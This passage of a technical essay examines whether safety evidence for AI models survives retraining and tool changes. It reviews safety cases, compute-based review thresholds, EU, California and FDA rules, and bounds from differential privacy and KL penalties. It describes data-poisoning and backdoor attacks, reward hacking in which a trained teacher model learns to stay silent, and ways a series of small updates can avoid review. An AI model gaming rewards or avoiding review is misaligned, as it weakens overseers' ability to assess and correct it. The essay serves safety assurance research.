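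| Novices do little better with the model's help than without it | Trial with novices using the text-only version | Falls, because novices now get a different product |
| The model lacks specialist knowledge of rare security flaws | Written test without tools | Survives, because the weights are the same |
| The tests brought out the model's full ability | Extra training and prompting to make the model do its best | Survives for the written test only |

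A claim that has lost its support may still be true, and the developer has to repeat some of the work to find out. Suppose the standard is 95% confidence that the model breaks into the simulated network in fewer than 10% of attempts. The original result, no successes in 50 attempts, puts the rate below about 6%. If the model succeeds 3 times in 50 with the terminal, the rate could be as high as 15%, and the developer can no longer make the claim.

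Further attempts might show that the true rate is below 10% after all. Or the developer could restrict the conditions of use by cutting the terminal off from the internet. That would prevent the model from attacking a real network directly, but the safety case would need a new claim that the isolation works, and evidence for it. The argument would then depend on what the model's surroundings prevent rather than on what the model is unable to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) anticipates a similar change in arguments about misaligned models. At first, these arguments may rely heavily on limits on the model's abilities, but as risk becomes harder to rule out, they will probably have to include monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the model's tendencies.

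How much of the safety case still holds depends on the tool. A web browser would also undermine the claim about specialist knowledge, since the model could look up what it doesn't know. If the tool were a calculator, the developer could probably keep all five claims and record a short reason for each.

### Dynamic safety cases

Developers release updates to AI models too often to redo the safety case by hand each time. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated system for keeping a safety case up to date. The system combines two techniques from self-driving vehicle safety, and the paper demonstrates it on a template for arguments about offensive cyber capabilities.

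The first technique, checkable safety arguments, links the safety case to records of the system so that software can compare the two. In the terminal example, a program could detect that the product's list of tools no longer matched the list in the safety case, and mark the claims that depended on it. The second technique uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim. For example, one indicator might be the success rate on the simulated network. If that rate rose above 5% in any new version, the claim that the model cannot break in would be marked for review before the rate reached the 10% limit.

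An indicator can detect only a problem that someone thought to measure. A system like this would easily catch the new terminal, but it could miss an equivalent of the train drivers' habit. For example, if customers gradually stopped reading what an AI agent asks them to approve, the system would miss the change unless the developer had been tracking how they respond. It also can't correct an argument that was wrong from the start. Cârlan and colleagues stress that getting the initial argument right matters most, especially for severe risks.

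Progress in automating updates to safety cases has been slow, even for conventional systems. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a literature review, found that industry still did this work by hand, which made it expensive and prone to error. The automated methods researchers had proposed overestimated how much of a safety case a change affected, and they rarely measured how large the effect might be.

### Whether a change to a neural network can be confined

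Impact analysis saves work only if most changes leave most of the safety case unaffected. In conventional software, programmers help to ensure this by dividing a program into modules that interact through defined connections, so that a change to one module should not disturb the others. Even then, it is hard to be sure that it won't. In *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid observe that traditional engineers commonly reuse trusted components to ensure safety, but that the complex interactions in software make its reuse hard to justify.

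A neural network has no such modules. Fine-tuning can shift any of its weights, and each answer depends on many of them. After retraining, every earlier test result is therefore evidence about a previous version of the network. A reviewer who marks all those results and follows the links upward will reach almost every claim and end up doing a full check.

The objection does not apply to the parts of a safety case that concern something other than the network. Evidence about server security, customer vetting or how quickly the company responds to incidents can remain valid after retraining. So can evidence about a classifier that screens users' requests, because it is a separate program that will treat a given request the same way whichever model is behind it. Evidence about a classifier that screens the model's answers is less certain to remain valid, since a retrained model may phrase a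 harmful answer in a way that is new to the classifier.

Another reply relies on the difference between possible and actual damage. Retraining may have changed any test result, but the developer can often find out with little work whether it did. Repeating an automated test is much less work than designing it, and a paired comparison with the old version needs fewer questions than a fresh measurement. This reply depends on the tests being sensitive enough to detect a change. Kaplan's set of harmful requests was too small to detect anything but a large fall in refusals, so a result of "no change" on it would be a poor reason to keep a claim about refusals unchanged. Some evidence, such as the trial with novices, is also expensive to repeat, and developers are most tempted to carry over old results in these cases.

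The objection is therefore mostly right about behavioural evidence after retraining. Impact analysis can still show which claims depend on which tests, and so which tests to run again, but it rarely justifies keeping an old behavioural result without some new measurement. It can work as intended for changes to tools, safeguards and conditions of use.

### Thresholds based on compute

Companies and regulators also need rules for deciding when a changed model must have a full review. Such rules compare the model with an earlier version, and it matters a great deal whether they keep using the same earlier version as the model changes.

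Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required a new comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo such an assessment. A model met this standard if automated tests in risky domains showed an improvement equivalent to at least four times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. If a model met neither threshold, it needed no further testing, though the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order an assessment.

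Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so small increases accumulated. Suppose each update multiplies effective compute by 1.8. After three updates, effective compute is 1.8³, or about 5.8, times that of the last assessed model, so the third update triggers an assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, the ratio would have been 1.8 every time and would never have reached the compute threshold. The six-month limit also ensured that slow improvements could not go unassessed indefinitely. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure the effect of those improvements.

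A series of updates could still go unassessed for just under six months if it stayed just below the fourfold limit. The rule was also based on capability, so it did not require a new assessment for a model that had become more deceptive but not more capable.

The European Union uses compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties under the AI Act. According to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original used, and the model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The modifier does the calculation, and the Commission's AI Office can challenge it. Further training by the original provider does not count as such a modification, because the guidelines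 treat it as part of the same model's lifecycle.

A third is a high limit for ordinary fine-tuning, though not for the heaviest reinforcement learning. In the best plan for the largest model in the small-scale experiments mentioned earlier, reinforcement learning used 39% as much compute as pretraining. A company that applied that much reinforcement learning to another company's base model would exceed the limit.

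Compute is easy to count but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Kaplan sharply changed a model's disposition with a few thousand medical questions, yet fine-tuning on so little data would not make anyone a provider. A series of modifications can also avoid the threshold. If four companies modify a model in turn, each using a quarter of the original compute, together they use as much as the first developer did, but none of them crosses the threshold.

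### Reference models in the EU code

The AI Act also requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. They can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code explicitly sets out a form of the differential check.

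The baseline in the code is a "safe reference model". Normally, the company must have put this model through a full risk assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office. It must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable. But a model that was already on the market when the code was published in July 2025 can qualify without the full assessment. For those models, the first premise of the differential argument, that the baseline was acceptable, may be supported by little more than the absence of known problems.

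A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability. Minor increases are allowed if they do not materially increase the risk.
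- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that it has increased.

The company makes this judgement itself, with a safety margin for uncertainty. If a model qualifies, the company does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk before release or give them access afterwards. It may also not have to publish a summary of its report. It still has to do its own risk assessment before release, but it can reuse any earlier parts that are still appropriate. The comparison therefore mainly reduces outside scrutiny. This is questionable, because the company makes the comparison and benefits if it is favourable, and an outsider might notice a difference that the company missed.

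The third condition also refers to *known* differences. A company that looks less closely at what training changed will know of fewer differences and so meet the condition more easily. The methods for comparing activations and outputs would help find such differences, but the code does not require them.

The code does not forbid a company from using a model that qualified by comparison as the reference for the next one. The reference model would need to have completed a full assessment, and it is unclear whether an assessment with omitted parts would count. If it does, small increases in risk could accumulate from one reference model to the next without any independent evaluation. This would be a form of the gradual decline that statisticians call bio-creep. The remaining protection would be the company's own finding, for each model, that the risks were acceptable in absolute terms.

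If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. This deals with inherited mistakes better than most of the rules here, which don't cover what happens to later models when the baseline turns out to be unsafe. But a model may keep its reduced requirements for six months after the reason for them is gone.

The code has a separate rule for changes to a model that is already on the market, based on the justification for accepting the model's risks instead of on a reference model. The company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include further post-training, more computing power while answering, and access to additional tools. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the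 change. Adding the terminal in the earlier example could therefore require a full assessment even though the weights stayed the same.

A series of changes that are each immaterial would not trigger this rule. However, a company must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception covers models that are similarly safe or safer with regard to every risk the company has identified, so a favourable comparison can remove the regular review that would otherwise catch small changes that add up.

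### Rules that leave the threshold to the developer

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law does not define a substantial modification, but it requires each of these large developers to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The developer therefore chooses how to measure change and which version to compare against, though the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations of the law.

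The law counts compute from the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward the 10²⁶ figure, so a developer cannot stay below it by dividing the training into stages. The law has no similar rule for adding up changes when deciding whether a model has been substantially modified. A developer that compared each version only with the previous one could make a long series of small updates without publishing a new report, provided that its framework described this method and the developer followed it.

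Anthropic's policy has moved from numerical thresholds toward judgement. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which has been in force since July and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, no longer includes the fourfold threshold.

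Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released to the public. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. A similar rule applies to models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automated research. Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that also has a role in approving changes to the policy.

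The baseline in this rule moves more easily than the old one, because an analysis in the document accompanying a model's release is enough to add that model to the baseline. If each new model has such an analysis and is only slightly more capable than the last, even a long series might never include a model that is significantly more capable than all the earlier ones. The regular risk reports limit this problem, since they must assess the remaining risk of the current models in absolute terms at least every six months. A series of small changes can therefore avoid the extra analysis between reports, but the reports still cover the resulting models. Anthropic may assess similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping, and that justification is also a differential argument.

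The policy also allows another kind of comparison, in which Anthropic may argue partly from how little its own models add to the risk from AI if that risk is high across the industry. This argument would show only that Anthropic's models don't make things worse, and the policy sets stricter conditions for it. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

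### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily requires a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that improves through retraining. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without seeking a new authorisation.

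The FDA's guidance for devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan for changes have three parts. The first is a list of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and their acceptance criteria, and the procedure for releasing the update. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks. In it, the manufacturer compares the device with each change to the unchanged device, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination. Assessing these combined effects addresses the fourth premise of the differential argument, that the differences are acceptable together, more directly than any of the rules for general-purpose models do.

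The plan for a program that finds signs of stroke in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the updated program still detects at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. The FDA decides whether the plan is good enough, and the manufacturer then decides whether each update complies with it. Because the limit stays the same, no number of compliant updates can take the measured rate below 92%. But if the program started at 97%, it could lose five percentage points over several updates without the FDA reviewing any of them. A plan that only required each version to be about as good as the one before would offer much less protection.

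The 2022 law also prevents these changes from shifting the baseline for other products. Many manufacturers bring a device to the American market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a version updated under the plan.

These plans work best for a device with one intended use, where the manufacturer can list the likely changes and decide in advance how to test them. The developer of a general-purpose model could write a similar plan for adding a particular tool or adjusting a safety filter. A plan for a new round of post-training would be much harder to write, because the developer would have to specify acceptance tests for behaviours that nobody yet expects the training to change.

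## Limits on how far training can move a model

The post-training checks described so far can miss what nobody looked for. Some training methods come with a mathematical proof that training cannot have made any outcome much more likely than it would otherwise have been. Such a proof could support the third premise by limiting how large the differences missed by a comparison can be. But its usefulness depends on what the new model is compared with, and the best-known guarantees of this kind do not compare it with its baseline.

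### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics without exposing the people in the data. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, defines it for any procedure M that takes a dataset and produces a partly random output. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set T of possible outputs,

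Pr[M(x) is in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in T] + δ

The number e is about 2.718. When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the output depends very little on any one record. In AI training, M is the whole training run, the output is the trained weights, and the randomness comes mainly from noise that the developer adds on purpose.

An old survey technique shows how randomness creates such a limit. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 75% and otherwise gives the opposite answer. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. One reply reveals little about the person who gave it, but a researcher with thousands of replies can estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes.

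The second parameter, δ, allows for outcomes that break the e^ε limit, and it has to be tiny. Suppose a procedure publishes one randomly chosen record out of n half of the time, and nothing otherwise. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/(2n), but it gives no protection to the person whose record it publishes.

The guarantee also covers anything people do with the output afterwards, as long as they don't use the data again. T can therefore be the set of all models that give a harmful answer to a certain request, which makes the privacy guarantee a guarantee about behaviour.

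### Many records and many training runs

If two datasets differ in k records, we can get from one to the other by changing one record at a time. Each step multiplies the limit by e^ε, so the total factor is e^(kε), and the allowance grows to at most k × e^(kε) × δ. This property is called group privacy. The table shows how quickly the protection fades when ε is 2, leaving δ aside:

| Records changed | Largest factor | Limit for an outcome that had a probability of 1 in a billion |
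|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a billion |
| 5 | about 22,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 10 | about 485 million | 49% |

Composition is the use of several procedures on the same records, such as successive training runs on overlapping data. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) proves that if k independent procedures each have a limit of ε, their combined limit is kε, because the probabilities of independent outputs multiply. When δ = 0, no smaller limit holds in general.

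That worst case requires the noise in every procedure to point the same way, which is very unlikely. Usually some outputs suggest that a record was present and others suggest that it was absent, so they partly cancel. Advanced composition uses this cancellation to give a combined ε that grows roughly with the square root of k, provided a small δ is allowed. For 100 procedures with ε = 0.1 each, basic composition gives a total of 10, or a factor of about 22,000. Advanced composition with a δ of one in a million gives about 5.8, or a factor of about 325. A developer could use such a total to limit the influence of any one record on a whole series of models.

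### What VaultGemma guarantees

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained under differential privacy from start to finish. At each of 100,000 training steps, software calculated how every example in the batch would change the weights, capped the size of each contribution, summed the results and added random noise. Over the whole run, ε is at most 2 and δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

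The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a document or a person. A long document fills several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records, so for a sequence that appears seven times, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, instead of 7.4. For 11 or more sequences, the allowance in the group formula is greater than 1, so the formula no longer sets any limit.

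In practice, the protection looks better than these worst-case figures. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly or almost exactly. It found no memorised text in this model, but it found some in every Gemma model in the comparison trained without differential privacy.

Private training made the model much weaker. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly on a trivia benchmark, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size. On easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 52% and Gemma 3 1B scored 71%. Google estimates that privately trained models are about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

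### What a limit on single records leaves out

Differential privacy lets a model learn anything that many records have in common. Vadhan gives the example of a study that links smoking to lung cancer. The result applies to every smoker, including those who did not take part, but no single participant's record determines it. If 100,000 training conversations contain flattery, a differentially private model can learn to flatter, since removing any one conversation would make little difference. A reward signal that favours flattery can also teach the model to flatter, because the guarantee compares two training runs with the same objective, and the objective affects both.

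Group privacy can't fill this gap, because comparing a fine-tuned model with one that learned nothing from its n training records requires setting k = n. For 10,000 records, even an ε of 0.01 gives a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Keeping the total factor small requires an ε of about 1/n or less, and Vadhan notes that below 1/n the definition stops being useful because the output hardly depends on the data. Differential privacy can therefore limit the effect of each record in an update, but not of the whole update.

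Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning has no effect on earlier training. Google warns that this may create a false sense of security, because the base model may already have memorised private text.

### Defending against planted records

Individual records matter most when an attacker has planted them. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, consider an attacker who may change up to k training records to bring the model close to some target. They measure the model's distance from the target, averaged over the randomness in training. If δ = 0, poisoning cannot reduce this average distance below e^(−kε) times its value with clean data. To cut it to a tenth, the attacker has to change at least ln(10)/ε records, or 24 records when ε is 0.1 but only two when ε is 2. If δ is above zero, the protection is weaker, and an attacker with enough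 records might reduce the average distance to zero.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded once the attacker controlled enough records, but they were less effective than the theory allows, so the real protection may be stronger than the proof guarantees. However, known attacks on generative models need fewer than 100 poisoned samples, and a guarantee of ε = 2 per record gives no useful bound against 100 samples.

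Splitting the training data gives another kind of guarantee. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divide the data into separate shards, train one model on each and let the models vote on every token. A changed record affects only one shard, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for one token and 30 for another. Changing 19 votes cannot change the winner, but changing 20 could produce a tie. To produce a particular harmful token that received no votes, an attacker would need to change at least 35.

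The last figure matters because Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between changing an answer in any way and changing it to something harmful. An attacker who replaces "You should" with "To" has done no damage, so a limit on specific harmful outputs is often more useful, as well as easier to prove. They certified an AI agent's choice of tools against an attacker who modifies up to 0.5% of the data. Voting reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, but it requires running many models for every answer.

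A backdoor attacker may alter both the training data and the input to the finished model. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the limits for both stages into one certificate. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, a very different setting from that of modern language models.

### Keeping a test set valid

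Developers who test many versions of a model on the same questions gradually fit it to those questions, even if the questions never enter the training data. They keep the changes that raise the score, and after enough rounds, part of the improvement may be specific to those questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use differential privacy to prevent this. The protected records are now the test items, and the developer has to learn little about any one of them. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works with a hidden test set and an open set that the developer can inspect freely:

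1. The developer asks for a score, such as the share of questions that a new version answers correctly.
2. The algorithm calculates the score on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, for example one percentage point, plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the developer receives the open set's score and learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If it is above, the developer receives the hidden set's score with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

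The number of questions that the developer can ask grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, provided that few of the answers reveal overfitting. But the constants in the theorem are so large that 100 questions, answered within five percentage points at 95% confidence with a budget of ten, require about 55 million test items. A developer with an ordinary regression suite of 1,000 items could still use the algorithm and probably benefit from it, but the theorem would not apply. The theorem also assumes that the test items are drawn independently and at random from the situations of interest, and a collection of old jailbreaks does not meet that assumption.

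A simpler method from Dwork and colleagues is to release less information. If everything the developer has learned from the test fits into k bits, the probability of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2^k. After five pass-or-fail results, for example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a misleading result rises to at most 32 in 1,000. A company could apply this by telling its training team only whether each version passed, although the team would find it harder to fix a version that failed.

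### Applying the limit to behaviour

To get a guarantee about an update, we can put the same kind of limit on the outputs of two models. For a prompt x and every possible answer y, require that

P_new(y | x) ≤ e^ε × P_base(y | x)

Adding this up over any set of harmful answers shows that the new model is at most e^ε times as likely as the baseline to give one of them. With ε = 2, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm rises to at most 7.4 in a million. The limit applies to every harm, so we don't need to list them. It also applies to several harms together, which helps with the fourth premise.

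The baseline has to be safe on the same prompt, though. If an unusual prompt already makes the baseline misbehave half the time, the limit gives no assurance about how the new model will respond to it. The possible increases also multiply across updates, so five updates with ε = 2 each could raise the chance of harm from one in a million to 2.2%. Similarly, a limit of 0.01 on each token becomes a limit of 10 over a 1,000-token answer. The formula also limits good answers as much as bad ones. If the baseline solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, an update with ε = 2 can raise this to at most 7.4 in 1,000. A limit tight enough to be reassuring would rule out most of the new skills developers train for.

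Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a decision rule with a limit of this type. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduces her work with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A system that always picks the highest-scoring plan will crash the market if that scores best. A quantilizer instead ranks the plans that a trusted baseline might produce and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the baseline's probabilities. With q = 0.1, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the baseline. If the baseline produces a market-crashing plan one time in a million, the quantilizer picks one at most once in 100,000 times, even if those plans score highest.

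The system has to quantilize over whole plans, because quantilizing each of 100 steps separately could make some plans 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely. It is also unclear how to train a system to do this, and a contributor to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak put a similar limit on copying in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). For each copyrighted work, the baseline is a model that never had access to it. A model is k-near access-free if, for every work, its outputs stay within a distance k of the baseline's. In the strictest version, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under the baseline. If a model that had never seen a poem would write it by chance with probability 10⁻³⁰, a model with k = 20 would reproduce it with probability at most about 10⁻²⁴.

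One way to build such a model is to split the data in two and train a model on each half. If the poem is in only one half, the model trained on the other half has never seen it. A combined model then gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If they summed to 0.5 before rescaling, no output is more than twice as likely under the combined model as under either of the original two.

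*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this definition and still enable someone to copy a work word for word. The guarantee covers a single prompt that does not depend on the training data, but not a long series of prompts or a prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. This criticism also applies to safety, because attackers choose their prompts and can try as many as they like.

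*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) adapts the technique to harms that nobody can detect by inspection, such as a well-hidden flaw in a computer program. Its algorithm combines several models without knowing which of them are safe. With two models, such as an approved baseline and its successor, the algorithm picks one at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the lower of the two models' probabilities for it, divided by their average. If both models give the answer the same probability, the algorithm always accepts it. If the new model gives it a probability of 3% and the baseline one in a million, the algorithm accepts it about once in every 15,000 times it is drawn. After a rejection the algorithm tries again, and after R rejections it declines to answer.

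The combined system is at most R times as likely to produce any kind of harm as the safer of the two models. This is close to the guarantee a differential check needs, and it requires no understanding of what training changed. How often the system declines to answer depends on the overlap between the models, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of the two models' probabilities. With R = 5, the system declines about 3% of the time if the overlap is 0.5, and 95% of the time if it is 0.01. Even harmless language models may have very little overlap. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always delivers a response after a limited number of rejections. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because many jailbreaks work on several models.

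### Why a limit on the average is weaker

In practice, developers rarely limit the largest change in probability. They more often use KL divergence, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines for two distributions P and Q as

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

P and Q are the probabilities that the new model and the baseline give to an answer. The multiplicative limit keeps ln(P/Q), measured in nats, below ε for every answer. KL divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) over the new model's answers, so an answer that stays rare hardly affects it, even if its probability rises by a large factor.

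To see how much a small divergence can hide, suppose that a harmful event has probability q under the baseline and p under the new model, and that all other answers become less likely in proportion. This is the cheapest way to raise the event's probability to p. The sum then has only two distinct terms:

KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Take q as one in a million and p as 1 in 350. The first term is 0.00286 × ln(2,857), or about 0.0227, and the second is about −0.0029. The total is just under 0.02 nats. So two models that differ by only 0.02 nats can differ by a factor of more than 2,800 in how often they do something dangerous. The next table gives the highest probability that the same one-in-a-million event can reach under each kind of limit:

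| Limit | As a limit on every answer | As a limit on the average (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02 in a million | 1 in 350 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 in a million | 1 in 84 |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 1 in 11 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 76% |

Averaging over prompts makes this worse. Suppose that only one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger and the new model behaves exactly like the baseline on all the others. An overall average of 0.02 nats then allows an average of 20 nats on prompts with the trigger. That is enough for the new model to always give an answer that the baseline would give once in 485 million times.

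KL limits on individual updates also can't be added together to limit the total change. A second update of 0.02 nats can raise the event's probability from 1 in 350 to about 1 in 52. The final model is then 0.17 nats from the original, more than four times the sum of the two updates. By contrast, two multiplicative limits of 0.02 would guarantee a total of at most 0.04.

### KL penalties in reinforcement learning

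In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly subtract β × KL from the reward, where KL measures how far the model has moved from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result of such training, which is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

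In theory, this gives the KL penalty a better guarantee than the table suggests. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training reaches the optimum, no answer becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely. That factor is again 7.4 for a β of 0.5, but it is 485 million for a β of 0.05, and developers have reasons to keep β small. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the penalty has to be weak for the model to improve substantially, and that a weak penalty also leaves room for large deviations. In the experiments of *ARMOR* (2026), an extreme penalty could keep training stable, but the model stopped improving. The researchers also reset the baseline to the best model so far, because penalising distance from the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly. With such resets, the penalty no longer limits the distance from the model that someone originally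 approved.

The guarantee fails if rewards have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of occasional enormous reward errors. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives 10,000 points to an answer with a baseline probability of one in a million. Raising that probability to 1 in 350 increases the KL divergence by 0.02 nats and the average reward by nearly 29 points, so only a very heavy penalty would prevent it.

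### When the baseline is an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit can fail even when it seems tight, because the base model only imitates the people whose behaviour we trust. A good imitator has to assign some probability to actions those people would never take, since limited data can't rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then find and amplify these actions, so that the trained model behaves very differently from the people while staying close to the imitator.

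Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of its data, giving more weight to shorter ones. For any program that predicts human behaviour well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts actions that maximise the reward. The data so far fit both programs equally well, so the imitator must give the second some weight. If the second is 20 bits longer, its weight is about one millionth of the first's. A model trained by reinforcement learning can therefore switch to maximising the reward after that event, and this adds a total of about 14 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it continues. More training data does little to prevent this, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

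Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral, an open language model, play both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to get cheerful replies, as scored by a second model, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teachers learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. They used much of their KL budget on the first few silences, after which silence was the obvious continuation and added almost no KL. A language model that compared the conversations preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

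A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who stays silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you", so the trained teacher was probably further from human behaviour than from the base model. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of silent replies stayed about the same or rose, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

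The theorem is about an ideal that no real system can compute, and the experiment supports only part of the argument. Silence was a simple strategy that earned a high reward, but this does not show that strategies with near-maximal reward are generally simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and say that present systems are too weak to show the full failure. They also defend KL divergence against one alternative, total variation distance, which measures the largest difference in probability for any set of outcomes. If training is limited by total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximise the reward, even with a perfectly trustworthy baseline. A finite limit on KL divergence at least prevents the trained model from taking actions to which the baseline gives zero probability.

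The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to that action, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a model that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model.

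The argument is somewhat weaker for a differential check, because people have tested and approved the baseline model in its own right, whether or not it faithfully imitates anyone. But tests cannot rule out rare behaviour, which reinforcement learning can amplify. A tester who sampled 3,000 conversations with the original teacher would probably never see a silence that occurs once in 22,000. A KL budget of 10 nats would allow training to make that silence certain, whereas a multiplicative limit with ε = 2 would keep it below 1 in 2,900. A reviewer would want the multiplicative limit, but it is much harder to enforce, because someone would have to show that it holds for every possible answer to every prompt. Other researchers instead try to certify a region of weights within which a model keeps a property it has already been shown to have.

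## Proofs that an update stays within safe limits

A regression test covers only the inputs in its suite, while neural network verification proves a statement about every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given picture by at most three shades of grey per pixel. After an update, a verifier can prove a limit on how far the new network's outputs are from the old one's. Some researchers instead prove that a property holds for every set of weights in a region, so training can move the weights anywhere in that region without losing the property.

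### Bounding the difference between two networks

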